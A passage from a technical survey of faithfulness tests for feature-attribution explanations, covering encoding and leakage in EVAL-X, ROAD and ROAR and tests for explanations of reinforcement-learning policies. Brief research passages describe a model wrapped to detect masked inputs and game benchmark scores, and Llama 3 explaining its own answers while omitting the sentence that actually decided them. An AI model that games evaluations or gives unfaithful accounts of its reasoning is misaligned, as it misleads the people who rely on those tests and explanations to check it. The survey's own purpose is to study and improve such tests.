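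Policies can have control-flow features too. A robot might use its camera in lit corridors and its distance sensor in dark ones, so the light level matters at every step. An explanation that lists only "camera" in some states and "distance sensor" in others would leave out the light level, yet a policy rebuilt from it could still work perfectly.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) show in *Hide&Seek* that a feature can disappear from an explanation even when it alone determines the label. In one example, a shop sells ice cream if and only if the temperature is at least 25°C. A selector and predictor trained together can blank the temperature on every warm day, so that a blank comes to mean "warm". The explanation then marks temperature as unimportant on those days. Ellinson and colleagues derive a minimum rate for such errors when the method fills blanks with a fixed value, and the rates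 in their experiments were often close to that minimum.

### Training the evaluator on random masks

Retraining cannot reliably detect these codes, because a network trained on the selected features can learn the code as easily as the original predictor did. Jethani and colleagues' solution, EVAL-X, trains the evaluator before it receives any explanation:

1. For each training example, keep or mask every feature at random, with probability one half each.
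2. Train a network to predict the label from what remains.
3. Give this network the features that an explanation selects, without further training, and measure its accuracy.

Because the training masks are independent of the input, the network cannot learn to associate a mask with a label. With enough data and capacity, it learns the true probability of each label given the values of any subset of features. The same reasoning applies to the masked fine-tuning of Madsen and colleagues, which also masks tokens at random.

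Jethani and colleagues used the same idea to build an explanation method, REAL-X. It trains its predictor on random masks, so the predictor cannot adapt to the selector. The MNIST results were:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

On chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, close to guessing. REAL-X also selected x₁₁ every time in the artificial data. Two radiologists ranked the methods' selections on 50 X-rays and put REAL-X first almost every time. This is evidence that its explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

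The 11.4% figure may slightly overstate the case against L2X. Random masks keep about 392 of the 784 pixels, give or take a few dozen, so the evaluator would almost never have trained on an image with only one pixel. Some of the fall could therefore come from unfamiliar inputs, the problem retraining was meant to solve. But no evaluator could get near 96% from the value of one pixel, so the main conclusion still holds. Masked fine-tuning should handle such cases better because it varies the share of masked tokens from none to all. Ellinson and colleagues raise the related difficulty that the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of features, and one network has to predict well from all of them.

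An explanation can also encode the answer in a way that scores well on EVAL-X. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, found that two simple encoding schemes achieve optimal EVAL-X scores. This can happen with a film review such as "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." The selector uses the whole review to determine that the verdict on the film is negative, then selects "terrible". That word describes the day, but it usually appears in bad reviews, so an evaluator trained on random masks predicts "negative".

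Tests that leave the model unchanged have a related weakness, because masked inputs are easy to recognise. Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to tell complete reviews from highlighted passages alone and from reviews with those passages removed. They wrapped a model so that it gave its usual answers on complete reviews but changed its confidence on the other two kinds of text. On film reviews, the *ERASER* comprehensiveness score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that LIME scored with the unwrapped model. An ordinary model wouldn't contain such a detector, but the result shows that these scores can change greatly while the explanations and the model's behaviour on normal inputs stay the same.

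### Defining encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a formal definition that covers all of these cases. Let v be a set of features, x_v their values and y the label. An explanation method encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

P(y | x_v, the method selected v) ≠ P(y | x_v)

The method's choice of these features gives information about the label that their values do not. Puli and colleagues distinguish three kinds of encoding: by position, as with L2X's single pixels; by prediction, as with "terrible"; and by leaving out a control-flow feature.

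They then ask whether a test can detect encoding. A test is a weak detector if no encoding explanation can get the best possible score, and a strong detector if every explanation that encodes scores below every explanation that doesn't. One of their examples has three random bits, a, b and c. The label matches a with probability 0.9 when c is 1, and matches b with probability 0.9 when c is 0. The encoding explanation selects a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never selects c itself.

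ROAR gives this explanation the best possible score. Once the relevant bit is removed, c and the irrelevant bit carry no information about the label, so the retrained network can do no better than chance. EVAL-X does better, by an amount that depends on the measure. The values below follow from the definitions. The log-likelihood is the average natural logarithm of the probability that an ideal evaluator assigns to the correct label, and values closer to zero are better.

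| Features selected | EVAL-X accuracy | EVAL-X log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant bit and c | 90% | −0.33 |
| The relevant bit only (encoding) | 90% | −0.44 |
| Always a | 70% | −0.61 |
| Always c | 50% | −0.69 |

The encoding explanation has the same accuracy as the complete one. Their log-likelihoods differ because the evaluator, given only a, gives its predictions a 70% chance of being right, when they are right 90% of the time. This probably reconciles two results that seem to conflict. Puli and colleagues use log-likelihood to prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector, whereas Hsia and colleagues describe it in terms of accuracy and a related ranking measure. Anyone who uses EVAL-X should therefore report the log-likelihood as well as the accuracy.

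Even then, the encoding explanation scores above "always a" and "always c", neither of which encodes, so EVAL-X is not a strong detector. Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X log-likelihood − α × (information about y in the choice of v, given x_v)

With a large enough α, every explanation that encodes scores lower than every one that doesn't. In the example, the choice of features carries about 0.10 units of extra information. With α = 20, the value Puli and colleagues used, the score drops from −0.44 to about −2.5. However, another trained model has to estimate the extra information, and a large α magnifies any error in the estimate.

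STRIPE-X detected encoding in REAL-X, the method designed to avoid it. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, in which a colour determined whether the upper or lower animal picture supplied the label "cat" or "dog". Limited to one patch, REAL-X selected the relevant animal every time and never the colour. Random masks during training had prevented the predictor from learning a code, but the selector could still use the colour to choose a patch and leave the colour out of the explanation. REAL-X had no such limit in Jethani and colleagues' experiments, so it could include the control-flow feature. Restricting an explanation to a few features therefore makes encoding more likely, even when the method is otherwise sound.

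Language models can do the same when they explain their own answers. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film. Some reviews ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The researchers asked the model to judge the sentiment and select all the words it had used. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that described the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective that was.

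Puli and colleagues note that the test evaluates an explanation of the data if y is the label in the data, and an explanation of the model if y is sampled from the model's predictions. Testing an explanation of a policy therefore means using the original policy's actions as the labels.

### When a selection cannot leak

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, derive a condition that rules out leakage altogether. They consider leakage about the label and also leakage about the values of the features left out. In their example, the label is the sum of two independent bits:

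| x₁ | x₂ | What the predictor receives | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x₁ = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x₂ = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x₂ = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The selector hides five of the eight values, yet the predictor can recover every label and every hidden bit. For example, "x₁ = 1" would not normally reveal x₂, but this selector shows x₁ only when x₂ is also 1.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has no leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. The selector in the table breaks this rule because changing x₂ from 1 to 0 changes whether it shows x₁. Methods that pick the top-scoring tenth of the pixels in each image generally break it too, because whether a pixel is picked depends on the scores of all the others.

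Their method, SUWR, satisfies the condition by choosing features one step at a time. The first choice does not depend on the input, though it may vary by chance. Each later choice depends only on the values already revealed, and the method cannot drop a feature it has selected. The sequence of choices also shows how the prediction developed.

A fixed list, such as the single ranking that *AGOP-IxG* applies to every record, also satisfies the condition. Using one list for the whole policy therefore avoids mask leakage, but it discards any information about when each feature matters. Leakage can still occur if the explained features are themselves outputs of a trained network, such as scores for named concepts.

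### How much the mask contributes

For ordinary attribution methods, which were not trained to produce a code, it isn't obvious how much leakage to expect. Rong and colleagues split the result of a retraining test into parts to find out. Let C be the label, M the mask and x′ the modified image. The mutual information I(x′; C) is the number of bits that the modified image reveals about the label, and it limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. They show that

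I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

or, in words,

evaluation outcome = feature information + mask information − mitigator

- **Feature information** is what the remaining pixels reveal about the label to someone who already knows the mask. This is the quantity the test should measure.
- **Mask information** is what the mask reveals about the label by itself.
- **The mitigator** is what the mask would still add for someone who already has the modified image. If the image makes the mask obvious, the mask adds nothing and the mitigator is zero.

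The picture with an object on the left or right gives a simple calculation. Removing the object leaves only background, and the two labels are equally common, so the mask is worth exactly one bit:

| | Grey patch | Patch filled in without a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Feature information | 0 | 0 |
| Mask information | 1 | 1 |
| Mitigator | 0 | 1 |
| Evaluation outcome | 1 | 0 |

The retrained network can always find the answer when there is a grey patch. If the evaluator instead fills in the background perfectly, the network can only guess, as it should when the explanation has found the object.

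To measure the mask information, Rong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 masks alone, as black-and-white patterns with no pixel values. The masks came from eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and three averaged versions of each. The best network reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a network trained on the full images. Another small network identified, almost without error, which pixels had been replaced by a fixed colour, so the mitigator was close to zero. Most of the accuracy that a retrained network keeps could therefore come from the mask.

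This is a flaw in the test and doesn't mean that the explanations were bad. A mask that accurately traces the outline of a horse will always reveal a horse, and the test measures that outline as if it were information in the remaining pixels.

Information can also leak without shapes in images. In *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) used small datasets built from AND, OR and XOR operations, whose inputs were independent and had no spatial arrangement. They found that attribution methods can still encode information about the class in the order of their scores. A policy that reads a few sensors could have the same problem.

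### Hiding the mask with ROAD

An evaluator can't easily remove class information from a mask, but can make the mask harder to see. Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each removed pixel with an estimate from its neighbours:

pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

The weights add up to one. Where several adjacent pixels are missing, the equation for each depends on the values of the others, so the evaluator solves the equations together. The evaluator then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled-in pixels by their smoothness. This method, which Rong and colleagues call noisy linear imputation, made replaced pixels much harder, though not impossible, to detect.

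It also made the results more consistent. Hooker and colleagues had found that attribution methods ranked differently when the top-ranked pixels were removed than when they were kept. Rong and colleagues measured the agreement between the two rankings with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With retraining, the correlation rose from −0.01 with a fixed colour to 0.61 with noisy linear imputation. Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad had previously been the worst of four related methods when the most important pixels were removed and the best when the least important were removed. Leakage should produce this pattern, because a revealing mask raises accuracy in both tests. With noisy linear imputation, the method came first in both.

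The original network can also handle the filled-in images better because they look more natural. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rankings of attribution methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.15 when a fixed colour was used. When the least important pixels were removed first, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.09. ROAD therefore skips retraining and tests the original network, which cut the time to evaluate one attribution method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

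Researchers still use ROAD to check for leakage. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, for example, reports that its method had the best overall ROAD score on three ImageNet classifiers. But tests that agree with each other could still share an error. Cai and colleagues object that many attribution methods measure importance relative to a particular blank value, such as black, so filling in removed pixels with other values may bias the evaluation.

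ROAD also depends on neighbouring pixels being alike, and in CIFAR-10 the correlation between direct neighbours is 0.89. A robot's battery level has no neighbours from which to estimate it. For inputs like this, Ellinson and colleagues replace unselected features with values drawn at random from the data, so that no single value means "missing". Ruling out leakage completely would require replacements that are consistent with the selected features, which is difficult to arrange. They instead draw each feature separately, and they found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features. Leakage could still occur with the robot. Its two sensors always agree, so a distance reading of "blocked" beside a camera reading of "clear" must be a replacement.

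### Blurred explanations score better

The arrangement of the mask can distort a test even when it reveals nothing about the label. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing part of a photograph at random. One removed scattered pixels and the other removed a single rectangle of the same total area. Neither uses any information about a network or even about the picture. After retraining on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, the accuracies were:

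| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle would therefore score as an excellent explanation under ROAR. This is probably because a rectangle can remove the whole bird, while removing scattered pixels leaves their neighbours in place.

Song and colleagues reasoned that blurring an attribution map should help for the same reason, because it gathers the highest scores into clumps. Blurring uses only the map, without access to the network or the image. By the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, it therefore can't add information about the network:

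I(Z; blurred map | X) ≤ I(Z; original map | X)

Z is the network together with the explanation method, and X is the image. If ROAR measured how much information a map contains about the network, blurring the map should not improve the score.

They tested nine maps, including some simple baselines, on three image datasets and removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, for 81 comparisons in total. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78. Replacing each pixel's score with the highest one nearby, which also makes the map clumpier, improved ROAR in 74 and ROAD in 76. Many of the differences were small, and the squared version of Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, showed no clear pattern. Before any blurring, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy within each dataset and removal rate.

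The inequality limits how much information a map can contain, but a map can rank pixels more accurately without gaining information. For example, if each pixel's score is its true importance plus random noise, averaging neighbouring scores can bring the ranking closer to the truth. Some of the improvements in these counts may therefore be deserved. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of bias because it contains no information about the network.

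It also casts doubt on part of Hooker and colleagues' ranking. VarGrad, the best method in their ImageNet tests, tends to select whole objects. A random rectangle caused a similar fall in accuracy on CUB-200, although that is a different dataset. Comparing VarGrad with random clumps of pixels would be fairer than comparing it with individual random pixels. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's smoothness along with its score.

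### A perfect score without information about the model

Song and colleagues also prove that a map can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the model. Their example has two independent random bits, X₁ and X₂, and a label equal to X₁. Depending on the model, the explanation method reports that either X₁ or X₂ is the important bit:

- If it reports X₁, the scores are (2, 1).
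- If it reports X₂, the scores are (1, 2).

The evaluator removes the higher-scoring bit and retrains. If the map names X₁, only X₂ remains and the new model can do no better than guess, but if the map names X₂, the label itself remains and the new model is always right.

We can replace each map with a processed one whose first score is the sum of the two original scores and whose second is that sum minus a small amount, say 0.5. Both original maps add up to 3, so every processed map is (3, 2.5). X₁ ranks first for every model, and the processed map reveals nothing about which model it came from. But it still gets the best possible ROAR score, because removing X₁ always reduces the new model to guessing.

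Song and colleagues prove this for removal. The reversal for keeping features is a derivation made here, not a result from their paper. Suppose the evaluator keeps the higher-scoring bit, blanks the other and retrains. The original map then gives perfect accuracy if it names X₁ and 50% if it names X₂. The processed map always keeps X₁, so the rebuilt model is always right:

| Map | Accuracy after removing the named bit | Accuracy after keeping the named bit |
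|---|---|---|
| Original, names X₁ | 50% | 100% |
| Original, names X₂ | 100% | 50% |
| Processed, always names X₁ | 50% | 100% |

The processed map therefore gets the best possible score in both directions. A model that used X₂ would be right only half the time, so a map that marked X₂ could explain that model correctly and still fail both tests.

The processed case has no mask leakage, because the map selects the same bit for every input. A fixed list prevents the rebuilt policy from inferring the answer from which features were selected, but the list can still describe the task instead of the policy. A simple way to check for this is to run the same explanation method on two models known to use different features. If the map is the same for both, a high score doesn't show which model it explains.

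## Applying the test to policies that act over time

A policy's actions help determine what it observes next, whereas a classifier's labels don't affect which photograph it receives next. For example, if a rebuilt policy makes the delivery robot swerve too early, the robot may face a wall that the original policy never approached, and the recorded data contain no example of what to do there.

### How small errors compound

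A policy's actions affect which states it visits next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this breaks a common assumption in statistical learning, that examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Suppose a rebuilt policy chooses the wrong action in 1% of the states that the original policy visits, and an episode lasts 100 steps. If the rebuilt policy recovers from each mistake immediately, about one step per episode goes wrong. If it can never recover, it has a 63% chance of going off course during the episode and spends an average of 37 of the 100 steps off course. In both cases, it chooses the same action as the original policy in 99% of the states the original visits.

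How badly errors compound depends partly on the kind of action. When a policy chooses from a short list, compounding can be mild. According to the literature review in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), changing the loss function that trains the imitator may then be enough to stop long episodes from making it worse. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that experiments favouring DAgger, which collects the expert's actions in states the imitator reaches, typically don't isolate the effect of the loss. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, such as motor forces, an imitator's error can grow exponentially with episode length even when the controlled system is stable.

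A low return can therefore come from the way the evaluator rebuilt the policy, even if the explanation lists the right features. One way to check is to rebuild another policy by the same procedure with all the original inputs, and split the performance gap:

rebuilding cost = J(original) − J(rebuilt from all features)

feature cost = J(rebuilt from all features) − J(rebuilt from explained features)

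If the three returns are 100, 94 and 92, the gap is 8, but only 2 of it comes from leaving features out.

### Noise from retraining

If using only the explained features lowered the return by 2, the drop would be very hard to detect in practice, because retraining the same policy can change its return by much more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. It then split the runs into two groups of five, and their average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). If one group had received all the features and the other only the explained ones, an evaluator could easily have attributed the difference to the features.

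*CRAX* (2026), a set of fast simulated tasks, indicates roughly how many runs an evaluator needs. It trained each of its baseline algorithms with 20 seeds in eight environments. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the final score was about ±90% of the mean. This fell to ±40% with three seeds and ±22% with five. In the hardest environments, it was still about ±30% with 20 seeds, because some runs failed to learn a useful policy. A few runs can also have similar scores by chance. In two environments, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20.

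Imitating recorded actions avoids the randomness of learning from reward, but the results still vary. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained policies for a robot arm with a method called Diffusion Policy. With the same 100 demonstrations, one seed gave a policy that succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and another gave one that never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations, the first seed's policy succeeded 3 times and the second's 7 times, but that second policy succeeded only twice when the researchers tested it again six days later. Evaluators therefore need to repeat both the training and the testing before they interpret a small performance gap.

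### Recovering a hidden feature from memory

Hiding a feature from a policy doesn't always remove the information, because a policy with memory can sometimes infer it from earlier observations. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not how fast it is moving. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) gave a network one frame at a time and added a layer that carries information from one step to the next. The network played well even when they blanked each screen with probability one half, and some of its units responded to events that unfold over several frames, such as the ball bouncing off a wall.

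Two successive positions are enough to replace a hidden velocity. Suppose a cart's position is x, its velocity is v, and a simulator updates the position every 0.1 seconds using

x_now = x_before + 0.1·v

The original policy pushes the cart with a force of −2x − v. An explanation says it uses only the position, so the evaluator hides the velocity and trains a new policy that can remember the last position. The new policy can calculate v as (x_now − x_before)/0.1, which gives

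force = −2·x_now − 10·(x_now − x_before) = −12·x_now + 10·x_before

If the cart moves from 0.40 to 0.43, its velocity is 0.3 and the original policy applies a force of −0.86 − 0.3 = −1.16. The new policy applies −5.16 + 4.00 = −1.16. The two policies always choose the same action, so the explanation passes the test even though the original policy uses the velocity directly.

Replacing positions with velocities is harder, because adding up velocities gives a position only if the policy knows where it started. *ODE-based Recurrent Model-free Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2023) found that simulated robot tasks were much harder when only velocities were visible than when only positions were.

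A policy can also learn about a hidden feature from the effects of its own actions. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) explains that a robot policy with memory can infer physical properties from its past states and actions. For example, if the delivery robot applies a force of 20 newtons and accelerates at 0.5 metres per second squared, it must weigh 40 kilograms with its load. The policy might therefore perform almost as well when the reading from a weight sensor is hidden.

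An evaluator can check for this by training a separate network to predict the hidden feature from the policy's memory. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) did this for walking-robot policies. The average error in predicting the position of the pelvis's centre of mass was 1.77 mm for policies trained with variation in the robot's physical properties, and 2.99 mm for policies trained without it. For most other properties, varied training made no such difference. If the prediction succeeds, the information is still available to the policy, although the policy may not use it.

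Memory can partly make up for a missing feature, so it helps to give the rebuilt policy no more memory than the original has. An evaluator can also hide the feature from the original policy without retraining it, but memory can partly compensate in that test too. When Hausknecht and Stone trained networks on normal games and then blanked some of the screens, the network with memory kept more of its score than the one without.

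### Keeping the policy's decisions only where they matter

Some explanations list the moments at which a policy's decisions matter, instead of the features it uses. An evaluator can test such a list by letting the policy act only at those moments. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, do this with a simple default action, such as repeating the previous action, everywhere else. They rank the states as follows:

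1. Choose a default action and a condition for success, such as a return above some threshold.
2. Run the policy many times. When a run first reaches a state, decide at random whether to use the default action there for the rest of that run.
3. Record whether each run succeeds.
4. For each state, count the successes and failures with the policy's own action and with the default.
5. Rank the states by how strongly the policy's own action is associated with success.

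If 80% of runs succeed when the policy chooses the action at a junction, but only 20% succeed when the default chooses it, the junction ranks high. The scoring formulas come from software testing, where engineers use them to find the line of code most likely to contain a bug. Because most tasks have too many states to rank one by one, Pouget and colleagues group similar states, for example by shrinking Atari screens to 18 by 14 pixels.

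They then kept the original action in the top-ranked states only, and measured how many states they needed to recover 90% of the original return. They also measured the share of steps at which the original policy was still choosing the action:

| Environment | States kept, by ranking | States kept, at random | Steps decided by the policy, by ranking | Steps decided by the policy, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
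| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| MiniGrid (navigation) | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 92% | 97% | 92% |

The share of steps is more informative than the share of states. In Space Invaders, the default action covers 70% of the states but only 7% of the steps, so the policy is hardly any simpler in use. In nine of the 17 Atari games where the method recovered the return, the policy chose more than 90% of the actions. In six other games, the method never reached 90% of the return. Pouget and colleagues explain that in the larger games, even after grouping, the runs used for the ranking never reached many of the states. The comparison with random selection also slightly favored the ranking, because they used four scoring formulas and took the best result at each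 point.

This procedure tests the original policy without retraining it. It shows where the policy's choices affect the outcome, but not what those choices are based on. For the delivery robot, the top-ranked states would be those just before an obstacle, whether the policy used the camera or the distance sensor. The top-ranked decisions may not distinguish a good policy from a bad one. In CartPole, a high-performing policy and a low-performing one chose the same action 80% of the time in the top-ranked tenth of states.

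### Randomising the critical steps

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second network to find the critical steps. At each step, this mask network either leaves the original policy's action alone or replaces it with a random one. Its training minimises

| J(original with some random actions) − J(original) |

while requiring a minimum share of random actions, since otherwise it could simply replace none. The steps it leaves alone are the critical ones. In Pong, they are mainly those when the ball is approaching the agent's paddle.

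Across ten games, randomising the other steps changed the return by 5.17% on average and 14.98% at most. This suggests that the policy's decisions at the critical steps are nearly enough to preserve its return. However, the mask network was trained to minimise this same change, so the result partly measures how well the training worked.

The fidelity test instead randomises the critical steps. The evaluator picks the continuous stretch of an episode with the highest importance scores, replays the episode up to that point, takes random actions until the stretch ends, and then lets the original policy finish. A large change in reward supports the explanation. Cheng and colleagues tested stretches covering 10% to 40% of an episode, using 500 episodes for each policy, and StateMask scored higher than three earlier methods in every game. They also used the explanations to choose which tenth of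 the steps to attack in Pong. Attacking the steps chosen with StateMask lowered the agent's winning rate by 85 percentage points, compared with 63 for the next best method.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, use the same fidelity test and give its score as

fidelity = log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

where d is the average change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the randomised stretch and L is the length of the episode. If randomising 10% of the steps causes half the maximum change, the score is log(0.5/0.1), or about 1.6. If it causes only a tenth of the maximum change, the score is zero.

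A high score doesn't mean that the explanation chose the right steps. Suppose a walking robot falls over, and loses all its reward, whenever it acts randomly for a tenth of an episode. Any stretch of that length, including one chosen by chance, would score log(10), or about 2.3. Comparing the explanation's score with that of a randomly chosen stretch would reveal this, much as ROAR compares against randomly chosen pixels. Some of the change in reward may also come from after the random actions, when the original policy has to resume from a state it may never have seen.

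RICE trains its mask network more simply than StateMask, by maximising the return plus a small bonus for each random action. This assumes that random actions are on average no better than the policy's own. RICE's fidelity scores were comparable to StateMask's, and training took 16.8% less time. But the assumption may fail for a poor policy. In the StateMask experiments, maximising the return directly gave less faithful explanations of policies that had not been trained well.

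Both fidelity tests apply to the original policy and concern when it needs to act. RICE also uses the critical steps as starting points for further training. In a driving task, this raised the policy's score from 10.30 to 17.03, compared with 11.72 when the starting points were chosen at random. This is good evidence that the steps help improve the policy, but the improved policy is different from the original.

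### Removing frames from demonstrations

The next tests restrict what a policy learns from. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames*, adapt ROAR to the recorded demonstrations that train an imitator. They argue that an evaluator can't sensibly apply a fixed mask to a live game, because the frames depend on what the agent does. Their method, R2RISE, removes random frames from the demonstrations instead, trains a new imitator on the rest and measures its return. The importance of a frame is approximately

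importance = average return of the imitators whose training data included the frame

The study used 20 recorded episodes of 1,000 steps each from two Atari games, Breakout and BeamRider, and removed frames in blocks of ten. For each of five removal levels and five random seeds, 100 imitators were trained. New imitators were then trained on only the most important or only the least important frames. In BeamRider, training on the most important frames always gave a higher return than training on the least important ones. In Breakout, this was true until the training data included about 60% of the frames, and beyond that the results fluctuated.

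Zheng, Zhou and colleagues also trained ten imitators with ten different masks and concluded from the spread in their returns that some frames matter more than others. But the robot-arm policies show that returns can vary just as much when the data are identical, so this comparison needed a control group of imitators all trained with the same mask. The comparison between important and unimportant frames is better evidence for their conclusion.

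Neither comparison tests the original policy. The imitators see every frame when they play, so the scores measure which examples help an imitator learn the task, not which features any policy uses to decide.

### When more information makes an imitator worse

A policy rebuilt from all the features can do worse than one rebuilt from a few. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two networks learn to drive by imitating a person. One gets images of only the road. The other also gets images of the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. This network learns to brake when the light is on. That rule predicts the recorded actions very well but fails when the network drives, because the light stays off until the network itself brakes.

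They reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the inputs in two control tasks and three Atari games. All the imitators had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to earn the same return, or never did. In Pong, the extra input improved the predictions and lowered the return. They also report results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving game, where some imitators received the car's past positions:

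| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (perplexity) on held-out demonstrations | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

This means the feature cost defined earlier can be negative, because leaving out a misleading feature can raise the return. It also means action agreement on recorded states can be higher for the wrong list of features than for the right one.

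To find the right features, de Haan and colleagues train a single network that can act on any subset of them:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

X is the list of features, and G is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features to keep. Multiplying the two elementwise (⊙) sets the other features to zero. Training draws G at random each time, independently of the state, so the network can't infer the action from which features were kept. With n features, one network represents 2ⁿ policies, so the evaluator doesn't have to train each one separately.

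One way to choose a subset of features is to run the policies in the environment and fit a linear regression that predicts the return from the features each policy was given. In two control tasks, this identified the true causes of the expert's actions after a few dozen episodes. However, the regression measures which features the task requires, and the original policy may have used different ones. If a robot has a camera and a distance sensor, and either is enough for the task on its own, the regression would give both equal weight even if the original policy used only one.

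Alternatively, they find states where the policies for different subsets disagree and ask the expert what it would do there. This tests the original policy if that policy is the expert. For example, a camera policy and a distance-sensor policy would disagree at the glass door, and the original policy's action there would show which explanation is right. De Haan and colleagues found expert queries ineffective in the Atari games and suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. That matters less to someone testing an explanation, who wants to know how the expert decides. The bigger difficulty is finding states where the policies disagree, because they may never do so in ordinary corridors.

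Later work addresses some of the method's limits. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on imitators that learn to repeat the previous action, and its method needs no access to the environment during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) change an episode's starting state and use the results to decide which features to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that influences the expert.

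### Trying feature subsets in altered environments

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, extend the single network for all subsets to policies that learn from reward. They use it to check whether an existing policy relies on a correlation that could break:

1. Find critical states, where the original policy expects more future reward than in any state it could reach next.
2. Train one network to act on different subsets of the features.
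3. Starting from each critical state, force one feature to an unusual value.
4. Run the original policy and the subset policies for a few steps in this altered environment.
5. Flag the state if a subset policy does much better than the original.

The subset policies are needed because the original policy might fail only because the altered task is impossible. If one of them succeeds, we can rule that out.

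In one test, a taxi must take a passenger to a destination. Its inputs include a description of the passenger that usually predicts the destination. Gajcin and Dusparic trained a policy to depend on the description by scrambling the destination input. ReCCoVER examined 16 critical states and flagged four, one for each possible destination, in which the taxi should drop off the passenger. A policy that ignored the description did better in all four. After they retrained the policy to use the destination once the passenger was on board, ReCCoVER flagged none.

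Another policy drove by copying the car in front and ignored the traffic light. The method flagged the state where the light is red but the car in front keeps going. The driver should ignore the other car in that state but watch it at other times to avoid a collision, so no single list of features is right for the whole episode.

This is the closest of these methods to the glass-door test, because it runs the original policy in situations where the usual correlations between features no longer hold, and uses the retrained policies only for comparison. But Gajcin and Dusparic knew the flaws in advance and considered only four of the 32 possible feature subsets for the taxi and three of 64 for the traffic task. They also worked out by hand which parts of the environment each flag applied to. The method can miss a feature that the policy uses if using it doesn't lower the return, so finding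 no flags doesn't confirm that an explanation is complete.

### Giving an explanation to new agents

In *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, Blakeman and Mareschal (2022) test an explanation by seeing whether it helps other agents learn. Their original agent combines a neural network with a small memory of states that the network evaluates poorly. After training, they run the agent once more and list the memories it relies on most, with the action it took and the value it stored for each. This list is the explanation, and new agents start with it as fixed entries in their own memory.

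In two grid worlds, where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding penalty squares, new agents given the explanation solved the task in about 250 episodes, much faster than agents without it. A control group received a "shuffled" explanation, made up of the same number of memories picked at random from the original agent's final run. These agents learned only slightly more slowly than those with the real explanation, so most of the benefit in the grid worlds didn't depend on identifying the key decisions.

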